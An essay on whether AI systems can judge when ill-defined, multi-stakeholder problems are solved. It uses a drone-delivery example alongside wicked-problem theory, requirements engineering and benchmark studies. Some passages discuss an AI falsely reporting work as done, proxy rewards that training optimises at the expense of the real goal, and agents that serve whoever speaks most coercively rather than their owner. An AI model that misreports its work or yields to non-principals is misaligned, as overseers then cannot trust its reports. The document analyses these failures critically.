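# Can AI systems tell whether a problem is solved when stakeholders disagree and objectives are hard to specify?

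## What it means for a problem to be solved

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draw up designs and plans as well as answer questions. Some of this work is easy to check. For example, anyone can test the solution to an equation by substituting it back in and seeing whether the two sides are equal. Most engineering and public planning has no such test, because several groups have a stake in the result, want different things, and have written down only part of what they want. A problem is ill-defined when its goals, constraints or test of success are incomplete, unclear or disputed.

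Experiments can only partly show whether an AI system can tell when an ill-defined problem is solved, because the answer also depends on what "solved" could mean for such a problem. Planners and systems engineers were arguing about this decades before language models existed.

### From a sum to a city

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI systems), shows how problems stop having an answer key as they become more realistic. It starts with an arithmetic problem that asks how many parts a machine makes in two hours at 45 parts a minute. The only correct answer is 5,400. At Level 1, a drone draws 200 watts for 30 minutes and the model must find the energy in joules, which is power multiplied by time in seconds, or 360,000. At Level 2, a drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h. It draws 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill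 first half, and the model must say whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery can support the trip. The flight takes twelve minutes and uses about 40 watt-hours, and the battery holds about 89, so it can support the trip.

The Level 3 task is to design a drone system for urban delivery that balances range, payload and cost, and to justify the design. The constraints are incomplete and the objectives conflict. Zhou and colleagues state that problems at this level have no single correct answer, and the models they tested did much worse on them than human experts.

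The benchmark draws its 43 Level 3 problems from nearly 1,000 modelling competition questions. So that answers can be graded, it includes only questions with an official rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the work. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means that somebody had already decided what a good answer to each open-ended problem contains, which is a large part of the job outside a competition.

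The examples from here on come from an invented case close to that Level 3 problem. A company, the operator, wants to run a drone delivery service over a city. It pays for the design work and wants low cost. People who live under the routes want quiet, and a clinic wants medicines delivered reliably, even in bad weather. All of them are stakeholders, meaning people or groups whose interests the solution affects, whether or not they commissioned it. The operator gives an AI system a page of requirements and asks for a plan covering aircraft, routes, landing sites and hours. The system returns a long document and a statement that the plan meets every requirement. So far, nobody has consulted the residents, who did not commission the plan.

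### Needs, specifications and the two gaps

The operator's page of requirements is the beginning of a specification, the written statement of what a solution must do and how someone will check that it does. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a "statement specification", which describes what the task should accomplish, from a "solution specification", which describes how to verify the result. The equation x³ − x = 0 serves as both, because it sets the task and can be used to check the solutions −1, 0 and 1. In ordinary software, a requirements document describes the product, and a separate set of tests with known inputs and outputs checks it. Their example of a task that lacks a clear specification of either kind is the question of whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2027. The term has no settled definition, and there is no clear way to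 evaluate an answer.

Much of what people want cannot be specified directly, so whoever writes the specification uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real objective. Residents want quiet, and an engineer can measure the average sound level in a street over 24 hours. A single flight at five in the morning barely shows in that average. The engineer could count complaints instead, but that number also falls when people give up complaining. In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues for judging AI by its effects on whole social and ecological systems. She gives an example of a proxy from social media, where platforms treat clicks, shares and viewing time as a measure of what users want. She cites an audit of Twitter/X which found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged and hostile content, and that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked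 for them.

Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 wording of the two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification proves that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it, and that it meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. Both use test, analysis, inspection and demonstration, but usually under different conditions. NASA's *Product Verification* describes verification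 tests as the work of engineers and technicians with instruments in a controlled setting, whereas validation tests need realistic conditions and typical users.

The same two checks apply to the requirements, before any product exists. In a presentation to a symposium of systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) set out the four questions that result. The example used here is the residents' wish for quiet.

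| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Are they correct and complete as written? (Does the noise limit name a place, an hour and a unit?) | Do they represent the real need? (Do residents mind the daily average, or single flights at night?) |
| **Product** | Is there objective evidence that the product satisfies them? (Do readings at the named place stay under the limit?) | Does the product, in real operation, satisfy the need? (Can people under the routes sleep?) |

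So a judgment that a problem is solved can go wrong in two places: between need and specification, and between specification and solution.

The Level 2 drone problem shows how easily a specification can fall short of the need behind it. The battery supports the trip described in the question, but a delivery drone also has to come home, and the question doesn't include the return leg. If that leg takes no more power than level flight, the round trip uses about 76 watt-hours. A 20% battery reserve, which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of robust design, leaves only about 71 watt-hours available, so the battery can't support the round trip with that reserve. The original answer contains no arithmetical mistake, and a checker who compared it with the original question would find nothing wrong.

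Faults between specification and solution are more ordinary. A plan may promise delivery in all weather when the simulation behind it covered only calm days, or it may list a noise test that nobody ran. A checker with enough patience can find these faults by comparing the specification with the records.

Pezze and Young, in a textbook on software testing, warn against confusing conformance to a requirements specification with meeting users' real needs, because the people who write specifications make mistakes. Easterbrook (2012), in the software engineering lecture notes *Verification and Validation*, writes that validation also involves checking whether the problem statement captures the real problem and whether the engineers accounted for the needs of all the stakeholders.

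Validation does not always close the gap, because in practice it also relies on documents. NASA describes system validation as confirming that products conform to stakeholder expectations "as captured in" a set of measures and a concept of operations, the document that describes how people will use the system. If nobody asked the residents, their wishes are missing from those documents too, and the drone service could pass validation while keeping a neighbourhood awake. The risk is probably greater for an AI system that works only from the text it receives than for an engineer who can visit the neighbourhood and hear the drones.

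Pérez-Ortiz describes a real case in which farmers use drones to apply less pesticide. The drones succeed when measured by chemical load per field. But most smallholders cannot get the technology, so according to her it speeds up consolidation into large monocultures, which depend on heavy pesticide use. No environmental metric for the field would detect this consolidation.

### Wicked problems

Sometimes a specification is incomplete only because its author needs another week of interviews. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that for a large class of social problems, no amount of work would complete the specification. They called these problems "wicked", meaning resistant to solution rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as those of mathematics and chess.

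Rittel and Webber were criticising an ideal of planning in which a system continuously searches out goals, forecasts changes, invents alternative strategies, compares their likely outcomes, monitors the results and feeds errors back for correction. They thought such a system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable. Levine, who teaches public policy, observes in the blog post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* that this process would have taken enormous labour in 1973 and that many people today imagine AI working in just this way.

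Of the ten features that Rittel and Webber list, the absence of a definitive formulation is the greatest obstacle to measuring whether a problem is solved. One can describe a tame problem fully enough for a stranger to solve it without further explanation. With a wicked problem, the information a solver needs depends on which remedy the solver has in mind. If the problem with the drone service is that medicines reach the clinic late, a larger store cupboard at the clinic is a candidate solution, and the relevant facts concern shelf life and refrigeration. If the problem is what the operator pays for each delivery, the cupboard is irrelevant. Some residents may see the problem as commercial air traffic over their homes, in which case the best service is no service. The relevant facts and remedies differ with each description, and no further fact about drones will show which description is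 right.

Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, whereas a chess game ends at checkmate and a mathematician can stop once a proof is valid. A planner can always consult another group or trace the consequences further. Planners usually stop because time or money has run out, which leaves open how anyone should decide when to stop.

The remaining features are similar. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of them because their consequences keep unfolding. There is no complete list of possible solutions. Each problem is a symptom of another, and the explanation people choose for it shapes the remedy they propose. Planners have no right to be wrong, because other people live with the results.

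Every wicked problem is also essentially unique, and every attempt at it counts, because nobody can undo the effects and start again. This makes it hard to test an AI system on such problems, since benchmarks rely on many similar problems and retries without consequences. A model's average score on forty past planning problems is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do on the next one than the same score would be in arithmetic.

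Rittel and Webber base the list on the argument that when members of a society hold different values, there is no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so policies cannot be "meaningfully correct or false".

### Does it follow that nobody can measure "solved"?

The argument against measurement, reconstructed from these features, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wicked problem has no fixed formulation.
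2. A test of success compares a result with some formulation of the problem, so without a fixed formulation there is no fixed test.
3. To measure whether a problem is solved, one needs a fixed test.
4. Therefore nobody can measure whether a wicked problem is solved.

If the argument is right, it applies to every AI system, including ones far more capable than today's. More intelligence would not help, because stakeholders have not agreed on what the problem is.

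People can describe a problem differently and still agree on some verdicts, so the second premise proves less than it appears to. A plan whose aircraft crash has failed under any description that anyone in the city would offer. A quieter propeller that leaves cost and reliability unchanged is better for the residents and worse for nobody. The argument therefore applies only to verdicts that change when the description changes. It is often possible to tell that a plan has failed, or that one plan is better than another, even where it is not possible to tell that the problem is solved. Rittel and Webber need not object to this, since they allow that solutions can be good or bad.

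In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) dispute the first premise. They review ten problems that AI2050, a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, aims to see solved by 2050, and ask whether these are wicked. They argue that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the problems are not, and that the way to make progress is to separate the parts of a problem that rest on facts from the parts that rest on values. Their example of a tame problem is city plumbing, because engineers understand the approaches well and can design something close to optimal. Designing a mass-transit system is much less tame because it involves many more choices, each with good and bad consequences to weigh. A largely factual problem should have near-optimal solutions once people agree on a loss function, a formula that turns many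 measurements into a single score.

Much of the drone case can be handled this way. Whether a given aircraft can carry a cool box to the clinic and back in a headwind is a question of fact. But the reply holds only "once people agree". To make the problem tame, someone has to choose how many sleepless nights count for as much as one late delivery. Even if the measurement that follows is excellent, the formula still contains the gap between need and specification. Leech and colleagues largely grant this. They write that the problems on their list that directly involve human values are "better candidates" for wickedness, with no stopping rules and no way to test a proposed solution. Rittel and Webber also left room for the reply. They argue that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems unless one first imposes "severe qualifications". Making a problem precise imposes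 such qualifications, and who gets to impose them remains in dispute.

It also helps to drop the idea that a problem is either wicked or tame. Leech and colleagues quote a review of 800 publications which found that most authors place the characteristics of wicked problems on scales from docile to intractable. Pérez-Ortiz sorts problems into four groups:

- Tame problems, such as turning the turbines of a wind farm to get the most energy, have a clear objective and directly measurable success. Standard AI methods suit them.
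- Value-contested problems call for a map of the wider system and for evaluation that displays the trade-offs between objectives rather than hiding them in one score.
- Knowledge-deficient problems need plans that hold up under many possible futures, because nobody can predict the effects with confidence.
- Fully wicked problems combine the difficulties, and whatever people do about them has to stay open to monitoring and revision.

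Under this scheme, the drone service involves several kinds of problem. Battery range is a tame problem, the balance of noise against cost is value-contested, and nobody knows how cheap delivery would affect the city's shops over ten years. An evaluator, human or artificial, can judge one part well and have nothing useful to say about another, so a single verdict on the whole plan is likely to hide important differences between the parts.

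The premises aren't specific to machines, so if they rule out measurement by an AI system, they also rule out measurement by a city council or a panel of engineers. They therefore don't show that humans can judge wicked problems and AI cannot. Levine roughly agrees. He sees three sources of wickedness: the difficulty of knowing enough, the presence of moral choices, and the question of who has standing to decide. When he asked ChatGPT and Claude, both implied that AI should not resolve such problems. This is weak evidence of what AI can do, since Levine attributes the refusals to decisions by the companies that built the models. He tentatively suggests that an AI system resembles a social institution such as a market, a body of law or a scientific discipline, which takes in vast human input, processes it by rules and produces answers. Such institutions already deal with uncertainty and disagreement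 about values without proof that their answers are right.

Levine does not find this reassuring. He suspects that the rules inside an AI system are worse than those of law, science or democracy, though he admits to bias, and he fears that people will accept its answers because they are instant and cheap. When a council approves the drone service, it makes a decision under rules that let residents object and later vote the councillors out, but its approval does not measure whether the service is good. An AI system's score has no such standing unless people choose to give it some. In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, Pesch and Vermaas go further, arguing that better administrative frameworks or methods cannot resolve wicked problems at all, and that officials should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. By that argument, a more accurate evaluator would not resolve them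 either, because it is just another method. A resident who comes to object, however, may be the only person in the room with information about what the specification left out.

### Solver, judge and reporter

The question "Can AI tell whether the problem is solved?" covers three different jobs. In the drone case, an AI system could be the solver, which produces the plan; the judge, which scores a plan, whether its own or someone else's; or the reporter, which tells the operator what it did and whether it finished. One model may do all three within an hour, which makes it easy to mistake skill at one for skill at the others.

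Evidence that a model can solve problems has to be kept separate from evidence that it can judge solutions, because one task can be much harder than the other. An equation may be hard to solve but quick to check. For the drone service, a language model can produce a plausible plan in minutes, but finding out whether the plan is any good may take a year and many conversations. Zhou and colleagues test models as solvers, using rubrics settled by experts who had already done much of the judge's thinking. A high score on their benchmark would be weak evidence that the same model could have worked out what belonged in the rubric.

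The reporter's job differs from both because it concerns questions that have true answers, however wicked the surrounding problem, such as whether the noise simulation ran and whether it covered windy days. The wickedness of a problem can excuse a judge's hesitation, but not a false report. A system that reports work as done when the record shows otherwise is overclaiming, and this can be established without resolving the disagreements over quiet, cost or medicine.

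AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend, depends on being able to tell whether a problem is solved, because its two main tools, training and oversight, both need a signal of success. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, so somebody or something has to score the attempts. Stoica and colleagues describe a reward model, a model trained to do this scoring, as a weak form of solution specification. They note that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made its striking gains in problem-solving and reasoning, where clear specifications are easier to write. In oversight, people or other AI systems check what a deployed system does and step in when it goes wrong, which they cannot do if a bad result looks like a good one. Where the true objective has no reliable test, both tools rely on a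 proxy, and optimizing for a proxy tends to make it a worse measure of the objective, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Leech and colleagues place the alignment of AI goals with human goals among the problems that look most wicked. In the drone case, a reward built from the operator's figures for cost and punctuality would train a system to write cheap, punctual plans but would not discourage it from routing every flight over the same bedrooms.

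## Finding out who is affected and what they want

Engineers call the work of finding out what people want from a system requirements elicitation. For an ill-defined problem it has four steps:

1. List everyone the result will affect, including people who have no dealings with the client.
2. Ask each party what they want and what they would refuse to accept.
3. Compare the answers, and write down where they conflict and what each party takes for granted.
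4. Take the written result back to the parties and ask whether it says what they meant.

An AI system can use documents to list who is affected and compare their answers about what they want. To ask for those answers and confirm them, it needs access to the people themselves or somebody who can speak for them.

### What happens when only the client is asked

If the AI system in the drone case asks only the operator, the operator will probably mention the clinic, because the clinic is a customer. The people under the routes neither buy from the operator nor sell to it, so they are the most likely to be left out. As with the missing return leg, checking the plan against the requirements would not reveal the omission.

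After the flights began, the omission would first show up outside the project's own records, as residents' complaints to the council about the five o'clock flight. The council might then ban flights over housing, and such a late requirement can invalidate parts of the design that had passed their tests. Suppose the operator has fitted a 100 watt-hour battery, which leaves 80 watt-hours after a 20% reserve. The round trip to the clinic takes about 76 watt-hours, so the design passes. Flying around the houses adds one kilometre each way, and level flight uses 6 watt-hours per kilometre, so the detour takes another 12. The trip now needs about 88 watt-hours, which is more than the battery can supply without using its reserve, so the design fails.

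It takes much less work to notice that someone is missing while drawing up the list than to find out later. One way is to start from the plan's physical effects, such as noise, cameras overhead and the risk of a falling aircraft, and ask who is close enough to be affected by each one.

### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Problem structuring methods help a group describe a situation when its members disagree about what the problem is. Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff developed one of the older ones, strategic assumption surfacing and testing. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions and suggest better ones, which existing techniques often failed to do. A later paper, *Assumptional Analysis*, aimed to make the approach more systematic.

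The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* divides the method into five phases. The drone examples are added here.

1. **Forming groups.** The organiser forms groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook, and each should start from a different policy option.
2. **Surfacing assumptions.** Each group meets separately and lists what its option takes for granted. Naming as many stakeholders as possible is a good way to begin. A group that favours the shortest routes might write down "residents will get used to the noise".
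3. **Debate within each group.** Members ask of each assumption whether it would matter if the opposite were true, and drop it if not. If residents will not get used to the noise, the routes have to move, so this one stays. The group then rates the surviving assumptions for importance and certainty. Those that are both important and certain become the bedrock of the plan, and those that are important but uncertain may need research.
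4. **Debate between groups.** Each group presents its ratings, and the others may ask only clarifying questions until all have finished. Everyone then debates the combined list. Agreed assumptions become premises, while the groups argue over the contested ones and may modify them.
5. **Synthesis.** Participants propose assumptions that might settle the remaining disputes. Whatever they cannot settle becomes an issue for investigation, and they record it in a planning book with what they know about it and what information they are collecting. When the decision falls due, they debate the new evidence and choose the assumptions to proceed from.

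The method is based on the idea that the best way to test an assumption is to oppose it. It has a weakness in a case like the drone service, because the Institute for Manufacturing draws the groups from "across company functions". The operator's pilots, accountants and lawyers would all be guessing about the residents. They would probably rate their guess as important and uncertain, which would at least show that someone should ask the residents, but it would be better to add a group of residents.

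A language model could easily produce the lists and argue the opposing side, but it is less clear that it would label its guesses as guesses.

### Documents that look as if somebody had asked

In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) compared language models with experts at writing down what a system is for. Their benchmark was a set of teaching documents written by faculty at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains US defence staff. The documents describe Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. The researchers divided these documents into about 52 passages and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude to write each one from a short description of the vehicle and its missions.

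They first measured how closely the results resembled the experts' text, using MAUVE, an algorithm that scores two bodies of writing from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (identical in distribution). With the first two versions of the prompts, every model scored almost exactly 0. The main change in the third version was a limit on the length of each answer, and with it GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. Because such a change can move the score from one end of the scale to the other, the score is weak evidence of whether the content is right.

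Two coders then independently compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's, with the experts' version, and a third analyst combined their findings. They identified three failure modes:

- **Premature requirements.** The document was supposed to state needs, leaving detailed requirements for later. Over half of the responses to 35 questions of this type contained unsupported "shall" statements. Asked for an "environmental" attribute, the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental regulations and treaties. Claude wrote that it shall operate between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius and withstand sandstorms, and gave no source for the figures.
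- **Unsubstantiated estimates.** Claude put the maximum cost of one vehicle at $383 million, where the experts had $0.6 million. In answer to a separate prompt, it put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, about a fifteenth of its own price for a single vehicle.
- **Overspecification.** For protecting forces, the experts asked for a probability of detecting mines above 0.95. Claude asked the vehicle to prevent or mitigate losses from enemy attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters and disease, which nobody could verify.

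The models did better at following a format and summarising context. They are now all several generations old, and Topcu and colleagues expected newer ones to do much better. The study also used only one set of expert documents, and the experts may have known things that the prompts left out. So the failure rates are of historical interest. The mismatch between appearance and content still calls for care, because a more fluent model could make it harder to see. For example, if the drone plan limits noise to 55 decibels at the nearest window, most readers will assume that somebody asked the residents, even if nobody did.

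### Interviewing people

A system that interviews people has less need to guess what they want. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models interview users about 101 website projects. Each project has a brief initial request and a hidden list of unstated requirements. GPT-5.1 plays the user and answers from the hidden list. The model under test asks questions until it decides to stop, and a language model acting as judge records which hidden requirements the questions uncovered.

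The best of seven models uncovered 32% of the implicit requirements. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' questioning more efficient but did not reliably uncover more requirements. The models did moderately well at uncovering requirements for how a site should behave and what it should contain, but uncovered almost none for visual style. Effective questions often came late in the conversation. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) also reports that free-form chat tends to produce generic questions early and is poor at bringing out implicit requirements. It proposes guiding the model with structured interviewing experience.

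The result for style is worrying for the drone case, because whether a resident minds the pitch of a propeller, or feels watched when a drone passes the bedroom window, is closer to a matter of taste than to a list of page contents. The test was also easier than the real job in one respect, because it supplied the person to interview. A model could score 100% on it and still fail to consult the residents.

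In another approach, people conduct the interviews and a model analyzes the transcripts. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this on twelve interviews about cybersecurity operations. Their system extracts the requirements people stated, infers others they did not state, and links both to passages in the transcript. The links make it easier for an analyst to go back to the person quoted and ask whether an inference is right.

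### Knowing when to ask

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, faces a smaller version of the same problem whenever its instructions leave something out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three possible responses: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption is often reasonable, because the reader can correct it. Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026) report that models often settle on one interpretation without asking. When prompted to clarify, the models in their experiments either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

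Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how missing information affects an agent's work. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs. They separately scored whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it followed the intended constraints.

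Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear. In some of those runs the agent sensibly stopped to ask for information, but the experiment gave no replies. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance by 73.0. This shows that an agent can finish a job normally while a rule that matters to somebody is missing, as would happen if nobody had given the drone planner a noise limit. It does not show disobedience, because the evaluators counted breaches of rules that the agent had never seen.

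Would asking have helped? Huang and colleagues estimated this by replacing the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same system on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success with complete information. On this estimate, answering the agents' questions would have let them finish much of the unfinished work, but most constraint violations would have remained. Since the formula changes only the runs where the agent asked a question, the remaining violations must be mostly in runs where it asked nothing. A missing goal tends to stop the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but the work continues when a constraint is missing.

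Training can make AI systems better at asking clarifying questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to clarify software tasks matched GPT-5's success while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

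These results apply only in part to ill-defined problems, because in the tests the missing information exists and the user has it. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, the tool that answers an agent's questions has access to the original, complete instructions. Li and colleagues reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the known correct answer. The drone service has no complete instructions to consult and no known correct answer to score questions against. The agent's questions go to the operator, who can only guess what the residents will put up with. The model in *Asking What Matters* learned to favour questions that the user can answer. This saves the user's time, but in a case like this it could discourage the agent from asking the most important question, which is what the residents will put up with.

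### Models as stand-ins for absent people

If the residents are hard to reach, a model can answer on their behalf. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, do this to test autonomous systems, including drones for fire rescue, against what stakeholders value. Their method keeps measurable outcomes, such as fire damage to buildings, separate from a stakeholder's judgment of those outcomes. Nobody can read a value for fairness off an instrument, so the method works from choices between pairs. The prompt to the model, GPT-4o in their experiments, has three parts:

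1. A description of the task.
2. The measured outcomes of two scenarios.
3. A description in words of what the stakeholder prefers.

The model outputs "1" or "2". A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses many such outputs to estimate how highly the stakeholder would rate any set of outcomes, and how uncertain that estimate is. The method then picks the next pair of scenarios to simulate, favouring pairs that would give the most information about the outcomes or the preferences, and pairs that the stakeholder is likely to rate highly.

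In the drone case, the first scenario might have 40 flights a day, all after 8 a.m., and the second 25 flights a day, five of them before 6 a.m. If the description reads "residents care more about undisturbed sleep than about the number of flights", the model should pick the first. To write that description, someone must already have learned this preference from an interview. The model then applies it, which is useful when there are thousands of pairs to judge, too many to ask a resident to judge.

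Parashar and colleagues checked reliability by varying the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and they report that the results support using language models as proxies. Such a check can show that the choices do not depend on incidental settings, but not that residents would choose the same way, because several models could be wrong about residents in the same way. The method also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences truthfully, that those preferences stay fixed, and that the full set of outcome measures is known in advance. If nobody has thought to count night flights, for example, the comparisons will leave them out.

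Jin and colleagues used 33 real interviews to check whether their simulated user disclosed hidden requirements at the same points as the real users did. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73, which researchers usually call substantial. But the simulated user was given the list of requirements. The result supports using a model to simulate people whose wishes have already been collected, but it is not evidence that a model can work out what an unknown person wants.

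Simulated answers can also hide disagreement within a group. If 60 of every 100 residents would rather have all the flights on one route and 40 would rather spread them out, a model given one description of "the residents" may choose the single route every time, turning a 60–40 split into 100–0. A higher temperature would restore some variation, but it would be random and wouldn't show that the 40 live under the proposed single route. Separate descriptions for shift workers, parents of small children and patients of the clinic would help, but only with differences their writer had thought of. The direct test is to ask a sample of real residents to choose between the same pairs of options, then compare their answers with the simulated ones, looking at the full split in each subgroup as well as the majority's choice. Without such a test, simulated answers are better used to prepare questions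 for residents than to replace their answers.

### Whom the agent serves

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, argue that current agents lack an explicit "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with, whom their actions might affect, and what they owe to each. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat and control of their own computers, and wrote up eleven case studies of failures. Each agent had a designated owner but also dealt with other people. According to the paper, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

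This is the researchers' explanation of what they saw, and they did not measure how often it happens. The participants were trying to make the agents fail, and agents built on the same models with different software might have behaved differently. An agent could also have this problem and still know a good deal about stakeholders. A language model asked who is affected by a drone service will very likely name the residents. Shapira and colleagues doubt that an agent reliably keeps track of such people and its obligations to them while it works. In the drone case, the operator writes to the agent every day, the clinic writes now and then, and the residents never write. An agent that attends to whoever wrote last would give the residents no weight, even if nobody were trying to mislead it.

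A partial remedy is to keep the list of parties outside the model, as part of the specification, with a note of where each entry came from. After a conversation with the operator alone, it might look like this:

| Party | What they want | Source | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Low cost, punctual deliveries | The operator's page of requirements | Operator |
| Clinic | Medicines on time, even in bad weather | The operator's account | Nobody |
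| Residents under the routes | Quiet, perhaps above all at night | The AI system's guess | Nobody |

Anyone who reads the last column can see that two of the three parties have yet to be asked.

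## Turning stakeholders' aims into criteria that can be checked

Suppose that somebody has now asked the residents, and they confirm that they want quiet nights. Nobody can check a plan against that wish yet, because two people could agree on every fact in the plan and still disagree about whether the nights would be quiet. A criterion replaces the wish with a test that different people can apply with the same result. When the aim concerns something measurable, a complete criterion has five parts:

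| Part | Question it settles | Example for quiet nights |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What does the evaluator measure? | The average sound level over one hour |
| Threshold | Which values are acceptable? | At most 45 decibels (dB) |
| Conditions | Where, when and in what circumstances? | At the bedroom window, in every hour from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Method of measurement | Where does the number come from? | A calibrated microphone during trial flights |
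| Decider | Who rules on doubtful cases? | A noise officer from the council |

If any part is missing, stakeholders can dispute the result later. For example, if no one has been chosen to decide and the meter reads 45.4 dB on a windy night, the operator can blame the wind while the residents blame the drones.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who use language models as judges, similarly recommends that users define the concept, state the criteria that stand for it, record the criteria's limitations and explain how any new criteria were validated. It also advises users to check whether a criterion borrowed from another setting still applies, and to design the evaluation around its goal rather than the tool's abilities. An engineer might go against this last recommendation by choosing an hourly average simply because the simulation software produces one.

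*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions also tend to make an AI judge's scores more consistent across differently worded prompts. But a detailed criterion can give consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing.

### Meeting the noise limit and waking the street

Suppose that a drone passing the window produces 65 dB for 10 seconds. Decibels are logarithmic, so every extra 10 dB means ten times the sound energy. To find the hourly average, one averages the energy over the hour and converts the result back to decibels. With n passes, the drones are audible for 10n of the hour's 3,600 seconds, which gives:

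L = 65 + 10 log₁₀(10n/3600)

Ignoring background noise, three passes average 44.2 dB and meet the limit, while four average 45.5 dB and fail. Three passes may still wake people, and the operator could repeat them every hour from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., making 24 in a night. The plan would still meet the criterion, but residents would not get the quiet nights they wanted.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because an average cannot distinguish a few loud events from many quieter ones. Lowering the limit to 39 dB would rule out even one pass at 65 dB, which averages 39.4. But it would also rule out ten passes at 55 dB, which have the same average and which the residents might sleep through. A limit on the loudest moment of any pass, together with a limit on the number of passes per night, would come closer to what the residents want. Somebody would still have to ask them, or measure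 their sleep, to find out what those limits should be.

If the street has a steady background level of 40 dB, three passes bring the hourly average to about 45.6 dB, and the plan fails. The criterion therefore also has to specify whether the limit covers all noise or only the drones' contribution, which a microphone at the window cannot measure separately.

An evaluator can find such faults early by looking for a plan that satisfies the criterion and asking the residents whether they would accept it.

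### Constraints and trade-offs

Some criteria are constraints, which a plan must meet whatever its other merits. A plan that meets all of them is feasible. Other criteria describe aims that can be traded off against each other. For example, a plan that costs somewhat more can be acceptable if it does better on another aim.

Combining mandatory requirements and preferences in one total can produce absurd results. Suppose an evaluator gives 40 points for cost, 30 for punctuality, 20 for noise and 10 for keeping a 20% battery reserve. A plan with full marks for everything except the reserve scores 90 and beats a safe plan that scores 80. An evaluator that treats the reserve as mandatory rejects the first plan before adding up any points. A software developer who took part in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) drew the same distinction between tolerable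 failures and criteria where "this must absolutely pass".

One aim can supply both kinds of criteria. A noise limit can be mandatory, with extra credit for plans that stay well below it. If everything important is made mandatory, there may be no feasible plan left. For example, if the clinic insists on emergency deliveries at any hour and the residents insist on no flights at night, no drone plan can satisfy both. Stakeholders also dispute which criteria should be mandatory, since the operator would probably prefer to weigh noise against other aims and the residents would not.

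### How people and models write rubrics

Experts write some rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of AI systems on healthcare conversations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Armor* that such expert work is expensive and hard to scale, so developers increasingly ask a language model to read a task and write the rubric. The criteria in a rubric, or items, usually carry weights. *Rubric Armor* gives every item equal weight, so the score is the fraction of items that the answer passes. Unequal weights let the writer distinguish major items from minor ones, but choosing them becomes political when the items represent different groups' aims.

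Yang and colleagues ask for items with three properties. Here they are with examples from the drone case:

- **Atomic.** Each item checks one thing. "The plan is quiet and cheap" should be two items, or a judge will not know how to grade a plan that is quiet and expensive.
- **Self-contained.** The item includes the facts needed to grade it. "Keeps an adequate reserve" relies on the judge's idea of adequate, whereas "keeps at least 20 watt-hours of the 100 watt-hour battery unused" does not.
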